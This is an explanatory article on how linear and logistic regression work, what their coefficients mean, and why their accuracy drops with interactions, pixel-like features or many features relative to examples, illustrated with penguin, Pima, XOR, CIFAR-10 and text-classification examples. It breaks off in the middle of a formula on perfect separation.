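# Linear and logistic regression on high-dimensional data: why accuracy falls and what coefficients can explain

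## How linear and logistic regression work, and why they are called interpretable

Linear and logistic regression are statistical models that predict an outcome from a weighted sum of features, which are input variables such as a patient's age or the brightness of one pixel. Linear regression predicts a quantity, such as a price or a length, while logistic regression predicts the probability of an event, such as a diagnosis or a loan default. Legendre and Gauss published the fitting method behind linear regression in the early nineteenth century, and both models are still standard tools in medicine, psychology, economics and finance.

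Linear and logistic regression are appealing partly because anyone can read the model, which is a list of numbers, one per feature. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which trains credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. But these models sometimes lose accuracy on data with many features, and their numbers are easy to misread. Both problems have several causes, and telling the causes apart requires some understanding of how the models work.

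### The two equations

A linear regression with p features has the form

ŷ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

where x₁ to xₚ are the feature values of one case and ŷ is the prediction. The numbers β₁ to βₚ are the coefficients, or weights, and they stay the same for every case. The intercept β₀ is the prediction when every feature equals zero. Each feature therefore adds exactly βⱼxⱼ to the sum. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, distinguish two readings on this basis: the coefficients describe the model as a whole, and the products βⱼxⱼ describe a single prediction.

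*Interpreting Regressors*, a chapter of online course notes, fits such a model to measurements of penguins at Palmer Station, Antarctica. The model predicts a penguin's bill length from its flipper length and species. Here is the arithmetic for two birds with 190 mm flippers, using the rounded coefficients from the notes.

| Term | Coefficient | Adelie penguin | Chinstrap penguin |
|---|---|---|---|
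| Intercept | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Flipper length in mm | 0.13 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| Chinstrap (1 if yes, 0 if no) | −8.0 | 0 | −8.0 |
| Flipper length × chinstrap | 0.09 | 0 | 17.1 |
| Predicted bill length | | 38.7 mm | 47.8 mm |

(The model also has two terms for a third species, the gentoo, which are zero for both birds.) The product in the fourth row lets the slope differ between species. The basic equation has no such term, so someone had to add it.

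A weighted sum can come out at any value, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. Logistic regression gets around this by applying the sum to the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability of its absence, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. If success has probability 0.8, the starting point of UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression*, the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the log-odds are about 1.39. Even chances give log-odds of zero. The model is

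log(Pr / (1 − Pr)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ

or, solved for the probability,

Pr = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ)))

*Logistic Regression*, from the same course notes, fits this equation to 200 Pima women, members of a Native American group with very high rates of type 2 diabetes. The features are diastolic blood pressure and whether the woman has ever been pregnant. Take a woman with a previous pregnancy and a blood pressure of 80. The intercept contributes −3.165, pregnancy contributes −0.468 × 1, and blood pressure contributes 0.040 × 80 = 3.200. The sum is −0.433. Her odds of diabetes are exp(−0.433), about 0.65, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.39. (The unrounded coefficients give 0.40.)

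The contributions still add up, but on the log-odds scale, so raising a feature by one unit multiplies the odds by exp(βⱼ), the odds ratio. For blood pressure, the odds ratio is 1.04 per millimetre of mercury.

### How the coefficients are found

Linear regression usually gets its coefficients by least squares. Given n training examples with known outcomes yᵢ, the method picks the coefficients that minimise the residual sum of squares,

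RSS = Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

Because the errors are squared, one error of 4 mm adds as much to the total as sixteen errors of 1 mm. The coefficients that minimize the total have an exact formula, β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY, where X is the table of feature values (one row per example, plus a column of ones for the intercept) and Y is the column of outcomes. The hat on β̂ marks an estimate. *Geometric Multiple Regression* derives the formula from a picture in which the predictions that a weighted sum can produce form a flat surface, and least squares picks the point on that surface nearest to the observed outcomes. This matters for high-dimensional data because adding a feature never shrinks the surface, so it never makes the fit to the training examples worse, even if the feature is pure noise.

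For logistic regression the usual criterion is maximum likelihood. Any candidate set of coefficients assigns a probability to what actually happened to each person in the training data. The woman above contributes 0.39 to the calculation if she has diabetes and 0.61 if she does not. Multiplying these numbers over all n people gives the likelihood, and the method chooses the coefficients that make it largest. In practice software works with the logarithm,

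ℓ(β) = Σᵢ [yᵢsᵢ − log(1 + exp(sᵢ))]

where yᵢ is 1 or 0 and sᵢ is the weighted sum for person i. (Applied to linear regression with normally distributed errors, maximum likelihood gives back least squares.) No formula yields the best coefficients directly, so the software improves a guess step by step, often by solving a series of weighted least-squares problems.

Fitting a logistic regression tends to be quick. In one example, *Logistic Regression* simulates 500 cases from a known equation with an intercept of 0.7 and coefficients of 0.2 and −0.2, and the fit converges after five iterations. The estimates are 0.94, 0.20 and −0.26, which are near the true values.

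### Standard errors, p-values and confidence intervals

A fresh sample of 500 cases would have given slightly different estimates. The standard error of a coefficient estimates how much it would vary from sample to sample, expressed as a standard deviation. For linear regression with independent errors of equal variance the formula is

se(β̂ⱼ) = S × √[(XᵀX)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ, with S² = RSS / (n − p − 1)

The standard error of feature j's coefficient grows with the scatter of outcomes around the fit and with the overlap between feature j and the other features, and it shrinks with more examples. Logistic regression has an analogous formula. In the simulation, the printed standard errors were 0.24, 0.018 and 0.043, so the three estimates differed from the true values by about 1.0, 0.1 and 1.4 standard errors.

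Software prints the standard error next to the coefficient, along with some quantities computed from the pair. These are the results for the Pima women:

| Term | Coefficient | Standard error | z | p-value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −3.165 | 1.077 | −2.939 | 0.003 | −5.355 to −1.113 |
| Previous pregnancy | −0.468 | 0.427 | −1.097 | 0.273 | −1.303 to 0.385 |
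| Blood pressure | 0.040 | 0.014 | 2.886 | 0.004 | 0.014 to 0.069 |

The z column shows the coefficient divided by its standard error (linear regression uses a similar ratio, t). The p-value is the probability of a ratio at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the true coefficient were zero and the model's assumptions held. For pregnancy that probability is 27%, so a true coefficient of zero would often produce an estimate like this one. For blood pressure it is 0.4%.

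A 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. For pregnancy this gives −1.30 to 0.37; the table shows a slightly different range because R uses a more accurate method based on the likelihood itself. Molnar explains in *Linear Regression* that if we repeated the estimation 100 times with newly sampled data, 95 of the intervals would contain the true weight, provided the linear model is correct. The logistic formulas also assume that the number of examples, n, is far larger than the number of features, p. Sur and Candès (2018) show in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* that these formulas break down when p is a sizeable fraction of n.

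### Three senses of interpretability

Lipton questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not, mainly because people make it without defining "interpretable". He distinguishes three kinds of transparency.

Simulatability means that a person can use the inputs and coefficients to work through every step of a prediction in reasonable time, as in the penguin table. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the fitting procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can describe the shape of the error surface and prove that training reaches a unique solution.

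Later papers have not used these terms consistently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) arranges them as nested levels, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This seems too simple, because anyone can evaluate a three-term formula on features labelled A, B and C without knowing what its parts mean. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) places linear and logistic regression under decomposability, and applies "algorithmic transparency" to the path from input to output instead of to the fitting. There is also no agreed way to measure these properties. For simulatability, *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey and counted how often people picked a formula's correct output from several choices.

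If the model has 10,000 coefficients, which makes the data high-dimensional in absolute number, it is no longer simulatable. Working out one prediction by hand would take about fourteen hours, at five seconds for each multiplication and addition. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective, but human patience is limited, and a large enough linear model can be less transparent in this sense than a compact neural network.

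Whether a model stays decomposable depends on what its features are. Ten thousand named laboratory tests each mean something to a doctor. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels also has 10,000 features, but Guidotti and colleagues point out that pixel intensities make sense to people only once they combine into recognisable shapes. Heavily engineered features are also hard to understand, and Lipton observes that linear models often need them to match deep networks. Even with well-named features, a coefficient gives the difference in the prediction with the other 9,999 features held constant, which is hard to picture. In every case, though, the products βⱼxⱼ still add up exactly to the model's output (in log-odds for logistic regression), so a reader can sort them and look at the largest.

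Algorithmic transparency holds up best, provided that only one set of coefficients fits the data best. If there are fewer examples than coefficients, or if one feature is an exact linear combination of others, the matrix XᵀX has no inverse and infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well. *Interpreting Regressors* gives the example of a model with an intercept, an indicator for treatment and an indicator for placebo. The coefficients (0, 1, 2) and (100, −99, −98) give identical predictions for everybody, although the treatment coefficient is 1 in the first set and −99 in the second. So with 10,000 features and 500 patients, plain least squares does not give a unique set of coefficients to interpret.

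### Restrictions that keep a model readable

Modellers often restrict a model before fitting it, for example by limiting its size so that there is less to read. The limit applies to the number of terms in a linear model, and to the depth or number of branches in a decision tree. Guidotti and colleagues also count the magnitude of the coefficients as part of a linear model's complexity.

A sparse model uses only a few of the available features and sets every other coefficient to exactly zero. Any model with 20 features is small, but one whose fitting procedure picked those 20 from 10,000 candidates is also sparse. The best-known way to fit a sparse model is the lasso, which minimises RSS + λ Σⱼ|βⱼ|. The penalty drives many coefficients to zero, and a larger λ removes more of them. Billa and colleagues use sparsity in linear models and size in trees as proxies for interpretability, because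 human judgements of interpretability are hard to compare across kinds of model.

Monotonicity means that as one feature rises and the others stay fixed, the prediction never switches between rising and falling. A plain weighted sum always has this property, since each coefficient has a single sign. A modeller may still want to choose that sign in advance. For example, a lender could require that more late payments never improve a credit score, which rules out a coefficient of the wrong sign even if it would fit the data better. In models that fit a curve to each feature, the constraint also stops the curve from changing direction. All of these restrictions can reduce accuracy.

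### Where prediction error comes from

To see what such a cost consists of, compare three predictions for the same new case. Let r be the average outcome among all cases with exactly these feature values, which no model using these features can beat on squared error. Let b be the prediction of the best possible weighted sum, the one that unlimited data would reveal. Let ŷ be the prediction of the model fitted to the actual sample. Averaged over new cases, the squared error of linear regression splits exactly:

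E(y − ŷ)² = E(y − r)² + E(r − b)² + E(b − ŷ)²

The three terms on the right are noise, approximation error and estimation error. *Geometric Multiple Regression* shows that the best weighted sum exists without any assumption that the true relationship is linear. The part it misses, r − b, is uncorrelated with every feature, and that is why no cross terms appear. For logistic regression the same split works with the log-likelihood in place of squared error. (The more familiar division into bias and variance, which courses such as Data 100 (2023) teach, is a close relative.)

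In a regression model, noise is the variation in the outcome that the included features don't explain. For example, two women may have the same blood pressure and pregnancy history, but only one has diabetes. When *Logistic Regression* adds age and blood glucose to the Pima model, the deviance, a measure of misfit based on the likelihood, drops from 246 to 194. Two useless features would have lowered it by about 2 on average. Much of the apparent noise in the smaller model therefore came from leaving out useful features.

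Approximation error occurs when the model's equation cannot represent the true relationship. The same notes simulate a population in which the log-odds are 1 − 0.8(x₁² + x₂²), so the event is most likely at the centre and becomes less likely in every direction. No weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ can match that pattern, even when fitted to a million examples, but adding x₁² and x₂² as features removes the approximation error.

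Estimation error comes from having a limited sample. In the earlier simulation with 500 cases, the equation was correct by construction, so the whole gap between the true intercept of 0.7 and the estimate of 0.94 is estimation error. This error shrinks with more examples and usually grows with more coefficients. Restricting the model often reduces it because there is less to estimate from the sample. However, a restriction can raise approximation error but never lower it, because fewer weighted sums are available.

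## Relationships that a weighted sum cannot represent

Approximation error can arise with only two features. The standard example is exclusive-or (XOR), where the outcome is 1 if exactly one of two 0-or-1 features equals 1, and 0 otherwise. A hallway light with a switch at each end works this way, since flipping either switch always changes the light.

### Exclusive-or

Suppose that the four combinations are equally likely and that nothing is random.

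| x₁ | x₂ | Outcome y | Best weighted sum | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

*Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks*, a programming exercise, solves the least-squares equations for these four points and gets two coefficients of zero and an intercept of 0.5. The outcome averages 0.5 whether x₁ is 0 or 1, and the same is true for x₂. Because the two features are uncorrelated here, the best coefficient for each is the difference between those two averages, which is zero. Logistic regression likewise predicts a probability of 0.5 for every case.

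Each prediction misses by 0.5, so the average squared error is 0.25, the same as for a model that ignores both features. There is no noise, because the features completely determine the outcome, and estimation error vanishes as the sample grows. The whole 0.25 is therefore approximation error, which more examples would not reduce.

A classifier has an easier job, because it only has to put each case on the correct side of a threshold. Say it predicts 1 whenever β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ is positive. To get all four points right it needs

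β₀ + β₁ > 0, β₀ + β₂ > 0, β₀ ≤ 0 and β₀ + β₁ + β₂ ≤ 0.

Adding the first two conditions gives 2β₀ + β₁ + β₂ > 0, and adding the last two gives 2β₀ + β₁ + β₂ ≤ 0, so no coefficients satisfy all four. Three points are possible. The rule "x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is positive" fails only when both features equal 1. (If that combination made up just 1% of cases, the same rule would be right 99% of the time, so the damage from an interaction depends on how often the awkward combinations occur.)

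According to *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of a university course, funding agencies took Minsky and Papert's 1969 proof of this limitation as evidence that neural networks were a dead end, and research on them stalled for nearly 17 years.

Linear regression can represent this relationship if we add the product x₁x₂ as a third feature, like the product of flipper length and species in the penguin model. Least squares then finds the exact formula, y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The two features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 changes the prediction by 1 − 2x₂, which is +1 if x₂ is 0 and −1 if x₂ is 1.

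### Why adding every product does not scale

A weighted sum can also fail on a single feature if that feature's effect is nonlinear. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons* chapter gives the example of income and loan repayment. An extra $50,000 probably matters much more to someone with no income than to a millionaire, so a straight line fits badly. Using the logarithm of income helps, because going from $25,000 to $50,000 then counts as much as going from $500,000 to $1 million. This kind of nonlinearity is easy to handle, since p features need only p transformations, or a few times that many.

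Interactions are a different matter. There are p(p − 1)/2 pairs of features and p(p − 1)(p − 2)/6 triples:

| Features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 3,072 | 4,717,056 | 4,827,120,640 |

The last row describes a very small colour photograph, with 32 × 32 pixels and three brightness values (red, green and blue) per pixel. It is high-dimensional in the sense used in most of this section, which is that the absolute number of inputs is large. With 50,000 training images, the model would have about 94 coefficients for every training image from the pairs alone, and least squares would no longer have a unique solution. Adding all products therefore removes some approximation error but can add a lot of estimation error.

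Searching for the few products that matter is hard too. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) tested a fast search method on artificial data with known interactions. With 10 features and a million examples, the method usually ranked all the interacting pairs above the rest. With 100 features, it needed at least a million examples to reach an average precision of 0.7, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and it did poorly when there were fewer examples than pairs of features.

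A kernel method can fit a weighted sum to a huge set of nonlinear features without computing those features. Instead, it uses a similarity function to compare each new case with stored training cases. But the time per prediction depends on the number of training cases, and the user no longer gets a short list of coefficients.

### Pixels, sound samples and word positions

A weighted sum works best when each feature counts for or against the outcome in roughly the same way in every case, as a late payment does fairly consistently in credit scoring. Image pixels don't meet this condition, because what one pixel's brightness indicates depends on the pixels around it. Dive into Deep Learning questions whether brightening the pixel at location (13, 17) should always make a picture more likely to show a dog, and notes that a linear model is bound to fail if inverting an image preserves its category.

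The arithmetic behind that remark is almost the same as for exclusive-or. If brightness is scaled from 0 to 1, a photographic negative turns each pixel value xⱼ into 1 − xⱼ. The contribution of pixel j changes from βⱼxⱼ to βⱼ − βⱼxⱼ, so the scores of a photograph and its negative add up to 2β₀ + Σⱼβⱼ, whatever the photograph shows. If a positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog", that constant must be positive for the model to classify a cat and its negative correctly, and negative for it to classify a dog and its negative correctly. The model therefore cannot get both pairs right. Few image collections contain negatives, but they do contain similar reversals of contrast, such as black cats on pale sofas and white cats on dark ones.

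Sound has the same problem. A digital recording stores air pressure thousands of times per second. If a recording of a steady 440 Hz tone starts 1.1 milliseconds (half a cycle) later, every stored value changes sign, although a listener hears the same note. Values that raised the model's score for that note now lower it. With text, one could define features by position, such as "the seventh word is *excellent*", but adding one word at the start of a review would move *excellent* to position eight, which has a separate coefficient. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, contrast pixels and words with the columns of a table, which have no order or adjacency. Swapping two columns loses no information, which they see as the reason models that treat each feature separately stay competitive on tables.

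Fawzi, Davies and Frossard (2014), in *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding*, trained classifiers to tell two textures apart, such as bark and woodgrain, from 12 × 12 pixel patches of photographs. They used a linear support vector machine, which thresholds a weighted sum as logistic regression does but chooses the coefficients by a different criterion. It classified 49.5% of patches correctly on one pair of textures and 49.1% on another, no better than guessing. A kernel support vector machine got 98.5% and 90.1% on the same pairs.

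The linear model probably failed because a patch can start anywhere in a texture, so each pixel has about the same average brightness for bark as for woodgrain. The two textures differ in how neighbouring pixels vary together, and a weighted sum of single pixels has no term for that. A shortage of data cannot explain the failure, because the kernel version used the same 1,000 training patches and there were only 144 features.

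Linear models sometimes do better than this on raw pixels. MNIST consists of small images of handwritten digits, all centred and roughly the same size, so ink in the middle of an image is fairly reliable evidence against a zero. In *Least Squares Revisited*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2013) got 14.1% error on MNIST with linear regression on raw pixels and 7.8% with logistic regression, compared with about 90% for random guessing. When they replaced the pixels with 8,000 random nonlinear functions of the pixels, the errors fell to 1.48% and 1.33%. Accuracy improved even though the number of features rose about tenfold, so high dimension had not been limiting the linear models.

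### CIFAR-10 with raw pixels and with convolutional features

CIFAR-10 is a harder test. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, in ten equally common classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Fawzi and colleagues trained one linear support vector machine per class on the 3,072 raw pixel values and picked the class with the highest score. Accuracy was 40.3%. A year earlier, Agarwal and colleagues had reported more than 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with linear regression.

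The difference lies mainly in the features. Agarwal and colleagues used convolution, in which a small grid of numbers, called a filter, slides across the image and produces a weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. One filter might give a high value wherever there is a vertical edge, so it can detect the edge anywhere in the image. Using the same numbers at every position also reduces the number of parameters. Erkek, Balci and Halay (2026) calculate in *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* that 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels have 1,792 parameters, while an ordinary network layer that connects all 3,072 inputs to 512 units has more than 1.57 million.

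Convolution helps a linear model only if there is a nonlinear step between them, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Agarwal and colleagues used filters that were either random or found by clustering, and added polynomial features (powers and products). About 400 filters were enough for more than 80% accuracy. Averaging the predictions of several models, each built on a separate set of features, raised accuracy above 85%. The best neural networks they cite, also trained without extra distorted images, reached 84% and 87%.

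The two studies used different fitting criteria, and only one averaged several models, so the gap of about 45 percentage points does not measure the effect of features alone. But both ended with a weighted sum, because an average of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

Other results from Fawzi and colleagues suggest that nonlinearity explained only part of the gap. Their nonlinear classifier, with 400 learned features per class, still had 46.6% error on the raw pixels, and a neural network with three hidden layers had 50.9%. None of these models used the layout of the image, so shuffling the pixels in the same way for every photograph would not have changed their results. The convolutional features did use the layout, and I would guess that this accounts for much of the remaining gap.

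Recent networks have surpassed these figures, reaching 98% or more on CIFAR-10. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports 98.4% for a small image network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then adjusted to CIFAR-10. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives 98.0% for CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. Not every network beats the old linear regression, however. The small convolutional network that Erkek and colleagues trained as a teaching example peaked at 74.8% on validation images. In many of these networks, the last step is still a linear model fitted to features that the earlier layers compute.

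### Additive models and explainable boosting machines

For tables with named columns, there is a compromise between a weighted sum and a neural network. An additive model replaces each product βⱼxⱼ with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the predicted average outcome. The function g leaves E[y] unchanged when the model predicts a quantity and converts it to log-odds when the model predicts a probability, as in logistic regression. If every curve is a straight line, the additive model is an ordinary linear or logistic regression. Otherwise it can represent the flattening effect of income or a U-shaped effect. A reader can inspect the model by plotting one curve per feature.

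An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is an additive model that builds its curves from many small decision trees. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the documentation of an open-source package, describes the training procedure. The software starts from a constant prediction. It fits a tiny tree to the current errors using only the first feature and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve, f₁. It then does the same for each of the other features in turn and repeats the cycle for many rounds. Because each step is very small, the order of the features hardly matters.

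After training, each curve is a lookup table. To make a prediction, the software looks up one number per feature and adds them to the intercept. You can sort these contributions by size, like the products βⱼxⱼ in a linear model.

Curves do not help with exclusive-or. Each feature takes only two values, and a straight line can match any curve at both, so the best additive model predicts 0.5 everywhere. Curves help partly with photographs and their negatives. A curve can give brightness 0.2 and brightness 0.8 the same value, which removes the contradiction between the two versions of a picture. But the curve for pixel (13, 17) still does not depend on the neighbouring pixels.

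Whether a formula contains an interaction is not always obvious. Lou and colleagues give the example log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃. The first term multiplies two features, but for positive x₁ it equals 2 log x₁ + log x₃, so the sum of two curves, one for each feature, can represent it exactly. The second term is a real interaction, so the model needs a separate term that depends on both x₂ and x₃.

EBMs therefore add terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for selected pairs of features, which a reader can view as heat maps. Lou and colleagues designed the method for selecting pairs, called FAST. It first fits all the single-feature curves and keeps them fixed. For each pair, it then splits each feature at a cut point, which divides the cases into four groups, and predicts the average remaining error in each group. It tries different cut points and ranks the pairs by how much the best ones reduce the sum of squared errors.

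In the exclusive-or example, the constant prediction leaves errors of −0.5, +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5. One cut per feature puts each point in its own group, which reduces the sum of squared errors from 1 to 0. FAST finds this pair even though neither feature has any effect by itself.

Lou and colleagues compared four models on a dataset of letters with 20,000 examples. Logistic regression had an error rate of 27.5%. Letting each feature's effect follow a curve reduced the error to 17.8%, and adding interactions between pairs of features reduced it to 8.6%. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had 6.2% error. Curves and pairwise interactions therefore seem to account for most of the linear model's disadvantage on this dataset.

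The model still cannot represent an interaction that nobody has listed and the search does not cover. Suppose the outcome is 1 when an odd number of three yes-or-no features equal 1, and all eight combinations are equally likely. For any fixed values of two features, the outcome is 1 exactly half the time, so no pair helps predict it. A model that includes all three pairs predicts 0.5 for every combination unless it also has a term for all three features together.

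By default, EBMs include pairs of features but not triples, and InterpretML describes a separate procedure for interactions among three or more features. CRAN's *Package {ebm}*, the manual for the R version, gives the default number of pairs as 0.9 times the number of features. For 3,072 pixel values, that is about 2,765 pairs, or 0.06% of the 4.7 million possible pairs. Users who know which higher-order terms to include can also list them themselves.

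*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gets the list of interactions from a more powerful model. Its method, TabDistill, fits a large pretrained network to the table, extracts the pairs and triples that the network relies on most, and gives them to an EBM. On 79 small datasets, the resulting EBMs ranked better on average than EBMs with pairs from FAST. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method would work with thousands of features, because every dataset had fewer than ten and therefore at most 36 pairs and 84 triples to choose from.

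### Why word counts often suit a linear model

Linear models often do well at text classification, even though it can involve more features than a small photograph has. The usual features are word counts, which ignore position. Most systems adjust the counts with TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one document and rare in the rest of the collection.

A count is a better feature than a pixel because a word has a fairly stable meaning. *Excellent* is evidence for a positive review almost wherever it appears. There is even an idealised case in which the weighted sum is exactly right. Suppose that reviewers picked each word independently, at rates that depended only on whether they liked the film. Let aⱼ be the rate of word j in positive reviews, bⱼ its rate in negative reviews and cⱼ its count in the review at hand. If the length of a review carries no information,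 then

log-odds of a positive review = β₀ + Σⱼ cⱼ log(aⱼ / bⱼ)

This is a logistic regression with coefficients log(aⱼ/bⱼ). If *excellent* is four times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, each occurrence multiplies the odds by four, and two occurrences multiply them by sixteen. Real writers do not choose words independently, but a weighted sum handles many small pieces of evidence well when they mostly add up.

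*When Linear Models Outshine the Fancy Stuff*, a blog post, tests this on IMDb film reviews. With 5,000 word features, logistic regression classified 87.9% of 25,000 test reviews correctly. A neural network with 100 hidden units classified 87.3% correctly, even though it could represent interactions between words. This was a single run with one small network, so the 0.6-point difference means little, but the result fits the idea that approximation error is low for this kind of data.

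Neither model in that test had information about word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have identical word counts, so any model based on counts, linear or not, gives them the same prediction. In the three-part split of prediction error, the resulting error counts as noise, not approximation error. A fairer test of word counts would compare them with a model that uses the words in order.

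*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) includes such a test. On 1,008 items from six tasks, logistic regression with TF-IDF features got 89.9% right, compared with 84.2% for Laya, a neural text encoder fine-tuned for this kind of decision. The linear models took 1.2 milliseconds per item, compared with 132 for Laya. Each linear model specialised in one task, which may have helped, and its features included two-word phrases and short strings of characters as well as single words.

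Adding phrases as features is a way of listing interactions by hand. A model with separate coefficients for *not* and *good* can only add them, so it needs a feature for the phrase to treat "not good" as worse than the sum of its parts. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 25 million ordered pairs, far more than the number of pixel pairs in a CIFAR-10 image. Grammar keeps the list manageable, because the most useful pairs tend to be adjacent words and most possible pairs never occur. In a study of software vulnerability reports, *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), the linear baselines use single words and adjacent pairs, drop terms that appear in only one document, and use at most 50,000 features. Because *not* and *without* can change what a report means, the baselines keep them, although text classifiers often discard these words as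 too common to be informative.

Some tasks depend on wording that short phrases miss. *Forgotten Words* (2026), a study of dementia detection from speech, uses TF-IDF with logistic regression to test for this. A strong result suggests that word choice is enough to separate the classes. A weak one suggests that the task needs a model that takes context into account, though it could also come from having too little data. *A Fisher's exact test justification of the TF-IDF term-weighting scheme* (2025) concludes that such weightings are no longer at the forefront of language processing but still work well in some specific classification roles.

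*Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning* (2025) builds on earlier work in which logistic regression with TF-IDF outperformed several networks from the BERT family, a widely used group of language models. The paper adds that such linear models perform worse when training data are scarce or some classes are rare. In those conditions, a weighted sum may still describe the relationship well, and the difficulty is estimating thousands of coefficients from too few examples.

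## Too many coefficients for the available data

Even when a weighted sum describes the true relationship exactly, estimation error remains. Estimation error can be larger than the noise when there are many features relative to the number of examples, which is what "high-dimensional" means in most of this section.

### How estimation error grows with the number of features

For least squares there is an exact formula in one standard case. Say that the features follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution and that the outcome is a weighted sum of them plus noise with variance σ². To keep things short, say also that every variable averages zero, so the model needs no intercept. The average estimation error on new cases is then

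σ² × p / (n − p − 1)

as long as p is at most n − 2. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, credit this result to Breiman and Freedman's work from 1983. These are the values for 1,000 training examples, in multiples of the noise variance:

| Features | Estimation error | Total error on new cases | Error on the training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
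| 500 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 900 | 9.09 | 10.09 | 0.10 |

The model with 900 features has the lowest error on the training examples and by far the highest on new cases. If the features are uncorrelated and have variance one, each coefficient has a variance of σ²/(n − p − 1), and the estimation error is the sum of these p variances. Going from 10 features to 900 gives 90 times as many coefficients, each with about ten times the variance. Keeping estimation error at a tenth of the noise variance requires 11p + 1 training examples, or 9,901 for 900 features.

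Correlations among features don't change the result if new cases have the same correlations. They make the individual coefficients less certain, but the errors offset each other in the prediction. Other feature distributions don't reduce the error much either. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) proves that, for any feature distribution, no fitting method can guarantee an error below σ²p/(n − p + 1) for every set of true coefficients. With p = 900 features and n = 1,000 examples, this bound is 8.9 times the noise variance σ².

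A useful baseline for these numbers is a model that ignores the features and predicts the average outcome for everybody. If the features account for half the variance of the outcome, ignoring them adds exactly σ² to the expected squared error, about as much as estimating 500 coefficients from 1,000 examples. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that least squares beats the average only while p/n is below s/(s + 1), where s is the variance of the true weighted sum divided by the noise variance. With s = 5 and 1,000 examples, least squares stops beating the average at about 833 features.

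Even a useful feature can make predictions worse, because including it removes some noise but adds a coefficient to estimate. According to the same formula, adding an independent feature improves predictions only if it explains more than 1/(n − p − 1) of the remaining variance. With 1,000 examples (n), that threshold is 0.1% if the model already has 10 features (p) and 1% if it has 900.

### Perfect separation in logistic regression

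Logistic regression can fail more abruptly. Suppose four patients have blood pressures 2 units below average, 1 below, 1 above and 2 above, and only the last two have diabetes. With an intercept of zero and a coefficient of 1, the likelihood of these outcomes is 0.41. It rises to 0.75 with a coefficient of 2, 0.987 with 5 and 0.9999 with 10. Every increase moves the predicted probabilities of diabetes closer to 0 for the first two patients and 1 for the last two, so no finite coefficient maximizes the likelihood.

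Perfect separation occurs when some weighted sum puts every training example on the correct side of a threshold. The maximum-likelihood estimate then doesn't exist, meaning that at least one coefficient is infinite (Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz, 2024, *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*). In practice, the software stops after a number of steps and reports very large coefficients, which give probabilities near 0 or 1 for most new cases, including those the model gets wrong.

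Many features make separation easy, even if none of them is related to the outcome. Suppose we label each of n examples by tossing a fair coin. With p continuous features, the probability that some weighted sum separates heads from tails perfectly equals the probability of getting at most p heads in another n − 1 tosses. For 1,000 examples, this is about 0.1% with 450 features and 99.9% with 550. In large samples, perfect separation therefore goes from very unlikely to almost certain around p/n = 1/2, as Cover proved in the 1960s.

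Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, extended this result to outcomes that do depend on the features. They assume Gaussian features and let n and p grow together with p/n fixed. If p/n is below a boundary h, the probability that the estimate exists approaches 1, and if p/n is above h, it approaches 0. The boundary is

h = min over t₀ and t₁ of E[(t₀Y + t₁YX − Z)₊²]

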